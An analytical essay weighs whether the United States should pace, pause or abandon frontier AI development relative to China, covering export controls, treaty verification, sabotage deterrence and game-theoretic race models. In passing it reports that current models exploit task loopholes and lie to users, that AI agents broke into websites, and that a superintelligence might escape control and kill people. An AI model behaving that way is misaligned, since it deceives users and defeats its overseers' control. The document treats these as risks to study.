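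Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. If smuggling, foreign data centres and Chinese factories cut the American advantage from 9 to 3, the factor of 17 would drop to 5. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is fairly reassuring about the factories. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is far behind Taiwan's TSMC, which relies on extremely complex lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has ever made. The group expects SMIC to be still catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial. It is less confident about smuggling and says that American enforcement of the controls has been mediocre. Parrack's case therefore holds only as long as Washington enforces its controls. A government that slowed its own companies while selling China the chips would lose much of the advantage that would let it slow down and stay ahead.

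Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, because nobody can measure the lead precisely. ChinaTalk points out that the usual estimates compare models' release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models for months. A government that thought it was six months ahead could be wrong by a third or more in either direction. Spending twice as much as China on research, as Parrack suggests, would leave a margin for error. The US could also speed up again, since it keeps its chips, researchers and laboratories under pacing. At 1.9 times the Chinese speed, a laboratory that had fallen one month behind would catch up in a little over a month. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. If AI were doing most of the research by then, the country in front would have better AI researchers, and a small accidental loss could be hard to reverse.

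### Other plans for slowing down alone

Parrack treats China's speed as independent of America's. *America First*, an essay written soon after the employees' open letter, questions that assumption. American companies often say that China will overtake them if they slow down, but also that Chinese models improve by copying theirs. These claims are in tension. If Chinese progress follows American progress, an American slowdown alone might slow both countries, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and says it lacks a good empirical basis. To test it, researchers would have to find out how much of each new Chinese model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

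Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and the AI Futures Project have also laid out ways for the US to pace its AI development. ChinaTalk argues that limits on compute would slow progress less than they appear to, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so by that estimate a laboratory that gave up half its compute would lose a little over three months.

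Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are more hesitant about pacing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they want the government to prepare for it without yet deciding to do it. The government would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and they want to avoid any rule that systematically disadvantages more cautious laboratories and countries. Meanwhile, they would extend the lead over China to gain influence in negotiations and time to manage risks. Since most of their preparations would be useful even if the danger proved slight, their plan is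 easier for a sceptical government to accept than Amodei's.

### American objections

Many American officials reject even a modest slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper citing Reuters. His point about China addresses only a pause, which Amodei also rejects. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made an argument that also applies to a slower pace. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If he is right, any delay hurts the US, and a slower pace is worthwhile only if it prevents a longer delay or if the gain in safety outweighs the lost months.

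Other people in Washington would accept pacing later. Several told Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, that they would be more comfortable with it once stricter export controls and measures against distillation had widened the US lead. None of them could say how wide the lead had to be. Qian expects the required lead to keep growing, because it is based more on fear of China than on any measurement of the gap. Much of that fear concerns Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power does not make up for missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at an American institution in 2025. If Qian is right, a promise to slow down once the lead is safe may never take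 effect, which in practice would make the middle position a case for racing.

### Chinese objections

Chinese commentators see the plan as disguised containment. Chen reports that a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from AI governance. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the newspaper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and he predicted that no company would slow down itself. In the same article, the trade researcher Li Yong described the talk of runaway AI as a story meant to protect the interests of capital. Beijing's official response was milder. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development of AI.

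The editorial is propaganda, and the analysts were speaking to a newspaper that supports their government. Anthropic's partial delay in November also counts a little against Ma's prediction. But the charge of containment is accurate about the chip controls. Amodei says openly that he wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible, and a Chinese official could believe he is sincere about safety and still see that the policy would hold China back.

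The export controls that make the plan's second step feasible may also make the third harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and in his subtitle he proposes trading throttling for pacing. Salib would therefore use throttling as a bargaining tool, whereas Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the two countries talk. The dialogue announced in September shows that talks are possible under the controls, but not yet that China would accept limits on its own research while they remain.

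Critics who take the dangers of AI seriously also have objections. The Toda Peace Institute points out that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system beyond control, would threaten people inside and outside Amodei's coalition alike, so an arrangement that excludes one of the two main developers leaves much of the danger unaddressed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic. Amodei hopes a leading company can draw others towards safer practices by example, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so its example does not make up for the extra speed. A country that leads in order to be careful faces the same objection, and would have to show that its care reduces the risk by more than its progress adds.

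### Slower, but still building

Amodei and Parrack offer reasons for a slower American programme, and nearly all of them would no longer apply if the programme ended. In Parrack's example, matching China's research takes 0.5 of America's nine units of compute. If the United States gave up research altogether, it would have 18 times as much compute for deployment as China instead of 17. But its models would stop improving, and after a few years its many AI workers would be outdated. It would also lose the ability to speed up again, because its researchers would find other jobs or move to other countries. Evaluators would have no American training runs to inspect. Scientists could still study the last American models, but those would resemble the systems being built in China less each year.

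## The case that no country should build it

Amodei's plan assumes that careful developers, given enough time, could build superintelligence and keep control of it. Others think that nobody knows how to do this or will learn soon. On their view, an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one, so building it first would not help the United States.

### Why the builder's nationality might not matter

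Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that superintelligence would cause human extinction if its makers used "anything remotely like current techniques" and understood AI no better than people do now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by four of their MIRI colleagues, summarises the reasoning and proposes a treaty to act on it.

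A modern AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody understands those numbers well enough to explain why the system made a particular choice, predict how it would act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Yet AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. American and Chinese laboratories train their models in much the same way, so both would face this problem.

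Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the failures of existing models as evidence. Despite developers' efforts to prevent it, users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. This shows that current training does not make a model reliably obedient, but not that a far more capable one would kill everybody. The researchers say they are offering general intuitions about the difficulty, not a full defence.

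Most experts who worry about extinction think it much less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the field, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei has said 10 to 25%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk is far too high to accept, since governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

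That argument supports a treaty, but it does not show that an American victory would be no remedy. At 10%, the winner would keep control nine times out of ten, and it would then matter a great deal who the winner was. The earlier inequality qk < 1 makes this precise. Let p be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, the same for both countries. Suppose that an American superintelligence under control would do no harm, while a Chinese one under control would do harm w, the weight given to authoritarian dominance. A Chinese superintelligence would then be worse than an American one by a factor of

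k = 1 + w(1 − p)/p.

With w at 0.5 and p at 0.1, k is 5.5, and a US stop alone lowers the expected harm only if q, the chance that China builds superintelligence anyway, is below 18%. That threshold rises to 67% if p is 0.5 and to 95% if p is 0.9. People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore welcome even a unilateral stop. But with p and q both at 0.9, it lowers the expected harm only from 0.90 to about 0.86, whereas an effective treaty would remove nearly all of that harm.

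Proving the danger would not by itself prove that a treaty is needed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the book's main claim from two others that the decision requires, namely that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for both much less fully.

### The Manhattan trap

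Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely may still have reason not to race to build superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind racing and argue that these are reasons not to race. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the power to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. If both are true, they think, a state that races would have to overcome three dangers in turn: war, loss of control, and the collapse of its own democracy.

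The first danger is war, because China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. A cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories might seem less risky to Beijing than losing its deterrent for good. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid such an attack. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but its electricity use, construction and recruitment would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, which requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Weak security would let China steal the American work and erase the lead, but better security would give China more reason to attack. In one war game about a race to very powerful AI, players who had fallen behind regularly started direct military conflict.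 The game shows that the motive exists, but because players risk less than governments do, it doesn't show how often governments would act on it.

This danger would remain after an American withdrawal. If China alone were building superintelligence, the same reasoning would give the United States a motive to attack Chinese data centres.

The case for racing also gives more reason to worry about loss of control, because no army could stop an AI capable of defeating them all. Katzke and Futerman add that a country's advantage from AI would probably be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep pace or step in. Fast growth would leave little time to find out whether methods of control still worked. A country could in theory pull away slowly, but they think its rivals would see this coming and act. This assumes the rivals would notice in time and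 be willing to take the risk of acting.

Aschenbrenner partly concedes the third danger, the end of American democracy. Katzke and Futerman think that a coup would be much easier for the few people in charge of a superintelligence, whether in a company or in the security services. A safe system would have to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Designing one would take legal and political work as well as engineering, and a fast, secret project would leave little room for that work. In the arithmetic above, this danger makes the American option worse and so favours stopping. If an American superintelligence under control had a one in five chance of producing a tyranny as bad as Chinese dominance, then with p at 0.1 and w at 0.5, the threshold for q would rise from 18% to about 35%.

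The trap applies only to people who believe superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. If AI changes the balance of power gradually, as electricity did, a government can seek a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say this was still the dominant view in American politics when they wrote. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They want the two countries to agree on a halt that each can verify, rather than a US withdrawal.

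### Stopping without a deal

Even if China refuses to sign any agreement, there is still a case for the United States to stop. American developers, one of the two main groups, could no longer cause an accident, and Chinese laboratories would have no new American models or papers to learn from. The resulting delay would give safety researchers and diplomats more time. By giving up something valuable, Washington would also show Beijing that it took the danger seriously.

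The size of these benefits depends on how China responds, and there are three main possibilities. China could take the lead and, with nobody close behind, have more time for safety than either country has now. It could stop too, having decided that it no longer needed to hurry. Or it could slow down without choosing to, because its laboratories had been following American ones.

If China took the lead without rushing, L might fall, but A, the probability of authoritarian dominance, would rise. Chinese companies also compete with one another, so they might keep rushing even without American rivals. If China also stopped, both L and A would fall, but its leaders would have to see American restraint as a reason to stop rather than as an opening. Slowing China involuntarily would require no goodwill, but its laboratories would still close the gap while the American ones stood still. After a pause,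 the two countries might be level just as the most dangerous systems came within reach, and neither could then stop to check its work without risking falling behind. Withdrawal would avoid this close race, but only by letting China pass the US.

If only the United States paused, it would lose its present lead in about half a year. If the United States and China both halted, without enforcement elsewhere, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Nobody knows how far superintelligence lies beyond today's frontier, so neither figure measures how long a pause would delay it.

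The strongest objection is that a country that has already stopped has less to offer in return for a Chinese stop. It would have to hope for its rival's restraint, like the country Glover describes that disarms alone in a nuclear stand-off. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue, the supporter of a pause argues that China has more reason than the US to accept one because China is losing the race. That reason would disappear if the US withdrew, because China would no longer be losing.

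A defender of stopping first can reply that the United States would keep much of its leverage over China. It would still have far more compute. It could keep refusing to sell advanced chips and warn that it would start building again unless China stopped by a set date. China would also still have its own interest in not losing control of an AI.

This reply works better for a pause than for a withdrawal, because the United States can threaten to resume only if it keeps the means to do so. But a pause is a weaker signal, since the United States gives up little by stopping if it can restart its laboratories next month. Nobody could doubt that it had stopped if it let its researchers go and sold its data centres. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake, so they rely more on inspection than on gestures.

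### What a country that has stopped could still do

A government that ended frontier development could still run its existing models, withhold chips from China, and watch Chinese data centres with satellites and spies. It could also prepare for a wider halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a halt, which they call an "Off Switch", before agreeing on whether to use it. A government that doubts the danger might accept this as insurance, because the same machinery would help stop terrorists from misusing AI.

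Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, compare four futures and rate the risks of each.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
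| Countries slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent, and even the halt gets a medium rating for it. The four futures do not include a US withdrawal. Unless the United States used its remaining power to bring about a joint halt or to threaten sabotage, a withdrawal would resemble private development under light regulation, but with China doing the developing.

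### Verifying a joint halt

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations. The coalition would ban new runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not need approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using the models they already had.

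To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new one as it left the production line. Scher and colleagues suggest finding the chips already in use through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Electricity use would also help, because a large data centre draws too much power to hide easily, but it would show only that the chips are running, not what they are computing.

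Owners would then have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored data centre. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in a week, so the limit on chips would do little to stop unapproved runs just above that lower threshold. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the centres, to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do much of this checking.

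Research is harder to police than chips. A better algorithm achieves the same capability with less computing power, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. It relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Now that AI systems help to design their successors, a laboratory could break that ban using its chips only to run existing models. Inspectors would need to know what those models were being used for, and so would have to see work that companies and armies want to keep secret.

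The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control treaties are rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman cite this finding and expect arms control for AI in general to fail for the same reason. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need exceptionally large data centres, and neither the economy nor the military would depend on the result until the project succeeded. They suggest keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run military AI, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. But frontier companies sell their best models to the public and use them for research, so the line between ordinary AI and a superintelligence project is less clear than this argument requires.

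They also argue that verification need not be perfect. If both governments believe that a race would be disastrous, each will cheat only when it suspects the other of cheating, so inspections have to make each side confident, not certain, that the other is complying. This argument depends on both governments holding that belief. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would have much to gain from a secret project, and only strict inspections would deter it. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology, and Scher and colleagues admit that the will does not yet exist. The MIRI researchers also list the drawbacks of their plan, which include losing useful AI, giving up the American lead and perhaps exposing secrets.

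### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some states might refuse to join a halt, and others might cheat. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and visa bans, but their draft also allows the coalition to disrupt the offender's work. A treaty text reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would oblige members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development in countries outside the treaty. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

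The threat of sabotage might also work without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that a state rushing towards superintelligence gives its rivals good reason to stop it, since it could end up dominating them or lose control of an AI that endangers everyone. The rivals could secretly sabotage its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. If every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would escalate, allow some view into their data centres, and build those far from cities.

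Making such threats requires only good intelligence and the means to attack, so in principle the United States could withdraw from frontier AI and still deter China. Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend this. They combine deterrence with competition in AI, and they want the United States to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make its own advanced chips. A country with older AI might also find it harder to break into Chinese systems, especially if better Chinese models were defending them.

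*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours both deterrence and cooperation over a race, argues that sabotage might delay the most advanced systems but would hardly stop progress permanently. It also warns that threats could escalate into war. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only option left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

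Barnett and Scher raise a similar problem about security. Laboratories must keep their models safe from terrorists while leaving foreign governments able to watch and sabotage the work. Amodei and Parrack want American laboratories to become much more secure against foreign spies. If Chinese laboratories did the same, the United States would find it harder to see what they were doing and to stop it. Deterrence also relies on knowing when a rival is getting close. Frontier training now needs many thousands of chips in one place, and a rival's progress would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread the work across many small sites.

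### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI shortly before Xi's visit in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The most concrete plan to come out of the visit was the channel for reporting incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected experts' views on how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought one side would probably notify the other if an autonomous AI agent broke into websites in either country, much as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments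 to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would take the dialogue further there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He wanted it to set up the channel, prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in control. The summit produced the understanding about military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition over AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,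 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Trump went further on 20 November, saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new step for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but said that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

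None of this limits what either country may build. The reporting rules and technical staff needed for an incident channel would also help to verify a halt, but registering chips and admitting foreign inspectors to data centres would be far larger steps. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow. He attributed this to competition, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. An American withdrawal would remove that obstacle, but it would also remove a reason for Beijing to accept limits on itself, which it might do in order to restrain American research.

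## What formal models say about stopping alone

Since 2013, researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to model races to build powerful AI. In several of their models, a country benefits from holding back if its rival does too. In one, a country with a good lead should sometimes hold back even if its rival does not. But a country that holds back in these models still competes, only more slowly, so the results do not apply to a country that leaves the race.

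### Two dilemmas

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race as a single choice by the United States and China, each of which picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophes such as loss of control.

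Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is only 1. The expected payoffs, with the American one first, are then:

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by accelerating: it gets 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c rises to 3, the game changes:

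| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| US accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to accelerate if the other does. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. In the RAND model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

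(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if c is the larger. The left-hand side, which is 2 in both tables, is what a country gains by sprinting ahead of a rival that holds back.

Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues say that whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the two governments judge the danger. They expect the incentives to favour acceleration until both governments recognise the risks and have some way to coordinate. Katzke and Futerman think a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because they count war and the end of democracy among its harms as well as loss of control. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to give the 2 to the wrong side.) With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival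 is at least 11% likely to do the same. In the table above with c at 3, it would need to think this at least 67% likely. The general threshold in the RAND model is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, so a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back when the catastrophe would be worse.

In the withdrawal scenario China is certain to go on, so whether the United States trusts it to hold back no longer matters. Only the right-hand columns of the two tables apply, and in both the United States does better by 2 if it accelerates. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this margin, because China's acceleration alone imposes the full loss on both countries, even if the United States holds back.

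Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a race where each side chooses when to deploy AGI. Tan describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and shows that this region grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan also explains that the more hopeful RAND result from Abraham and colleagues does not apply to this race because they describe countries choosing before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating.

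The cancellation depends on the catastrophe striking both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, includes a game in which reckless developers endanger only themselves. When the risk in that game is above about 92%, caution is the best choice even against a reckless rival, because the cautious player survives the rival's disaster. This result does not apply to an uncontrolled superintelligence, which the cautious side would not survive either.

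The cancellation also depends on the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. If the harm when both countries accelerate were 6 instead of 3, the United States would get 0 by accelerating and 1 by holding back, so it should hold back even if China accelerates.

### The first model of an AI race

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). It models several teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

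If μ and e are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. With five teams, it would be 80%. If every team knew every other team's capability, the chance would be 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Less enmity always helps. In the first example, where neither of the two teams knows any capabilities, halving e removes the danger.

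The result on the number of teams offers some support for withdrawal. If one of two teams leaves, the other has no reason to cut safety, and the risk in the model falls to zero. Whether the team that leaves is better off depends on how much it minds losing. With μ and e both at 1, it gets 0 by leaving and 0.25 by staying. If recklessness matters far more than skill (μ = 0.2) and enmity is moderate (e = 0.5), it gets 0.5 by leaving and only 0.15 by staying. An American exit would have a smaller effect than in this two-team case, because several Chinese companies would still be competing with one another.

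### When a leader should pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this model to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Each of two countries either races or pauses. The leader should pause even if its rival races when

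C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · P_lose − 1.

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, not the enmity between teams. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The harm of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 |
| s | The chance that a country which races and wins keeps control; a country that pauses has a chance of 1 |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W |
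| Δ | The leader's advantage in capability, 0 if the two are level |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence; the larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory |
| P_lose | The leader's chance of losing if both make the same choice, equal to 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) |
| B | The boost from racing against a rival that pauses, equal to (1 − s)/σ |

The formula follows from the payoffs, although equation 5 in the appendix, an intermediate step, contains a misprint. It has s − 1 − sW where the payoffs give sW, which would make the threshold negative, so that a leader should always pause. The correct condition is easier to read in the form

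(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ sW(e^B − 1)P_lose.

The left-hand side grows with the probability and harm of a catastrophe, while the right-hand side grows with the winner's gain and how much pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a country that is level with its rival should pause alone only if C is at least about 8.9. If the country has a lead of Δ = 0.2, which would give it an 88% chance of winning if both raced, the threshold drops to 1.35. Raising σ to 0.2 with the same lead lowers the threshold to 0.70, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when the outcome is more uncertain.

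These values of C can be converted to w, the earlier weight on authoritarian dominance. Losing to a rival is worse than winning by W, and catastrophe is worse than winning by 1 + C, so w is W/(1 + C). A country level with its rival should pause alone only if w is below about 0.10. A leader with Δ = 0.2 should pause alone if w is below 0.43, or below 0.59 when σ is 0.2.

The model has similar thresholds for the laggard, and for pausing when the rival pauses too. Together they produce four possible "worlds". With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, they fall as follows:

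| Stable outcome, and its name in the paper | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | C below 1.6 | C below 1.35 |
| Both race or both pause (Trust) | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Does not occur | C from 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and so may be moving towards the worlds in which a pause is stable. In the Subversion world, a leader pauses even though it knows its rival will race. None of these models shows that a country should stop alone, but this result comes as close as any.

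The 15% is the weakest number in the calculation. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of around a 5% chance of extinction, the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, and an older survey that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. These figures show that 15% is not extreme, but it isn't derived from them, and the surveys did not cover the case of a country racing at a particular level of safety.

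The model also uses 1 − s for both the risk that a racing country runs and the speed it gains, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. For the leader with Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, lowering the risk to 5% lowers the threshold from 1.35 to about 0.5, and raising the risk to 30% raises the threshold to 4.3. Greater danger thus makes a lone pause harder to justify, which seems backwards. If the risk changes but the speed gain stays at its original size, the result reverses. The threshold is then 6.9 at 5% risk, and at 30% the leader should pause whatever C is. The case for pausing alone therefore depends on how much speed a country gains by taking risks, and nobody has measured that.

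A country that pauses and still wins also runs no risk at all in this model. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption.

### Why leaving is different

Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt, but model it only as a loss of 0.15 in capability. A leader with Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1 that pauses while its rival races still has a 62% chance of winning. The pause cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because the careful country still usually wins. It also raises the chance that the rival wins and keeps control from 10% to 32%. If C is high enough, the lower risk of catastrophe outweighs the higher chance of a rival victory.

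A country that withdraws cannot win. Suppose that the United States leaves for good, and that China then certainly builds superintelligence with the same care, s, as it would have taken in a race. The American payoff from leaving is

s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C.

If the United States races instead, and wins with probability P, its payoff is

s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C + PsW.

The two lines differ only by PsW, so racing beats leaving by that amount whatever C is. With P at 0.88, s at 0.85 and W, the value of winning safely, at 1, the difference is about 0.75. As in the RAND tables, racing comes out ahead because the catastrophe is equally likely either way, and the United States gives up only its own chance of winning if it leaves.

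Both conditions, that China certainly builds and that it takes no more care alone, are strong. Leaving can lower the risk only if it changes whether China builds superintelligence, when it does so, or how carefully. Suppose that China would still build it but, with nobody to race against, would keep control with a higher probability s′. With W at 1, leaving is then better if

s′ − s > Ps/C.

For a leader whose P is 0.88 and who estimates C at 8.9, China's risk would have to fall from 15% to below about 6.6%. At C = 1.35, no reduction in that risk would be enough.

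*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more capable firm is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms can either race or pace themselves. Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader advances some distance beyond the safety research and then waits for that research or its rival. The firms race if the danger is low. Racing and pacing are both stable at intermediate levels of danger, and only pacing is stable at high levels. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

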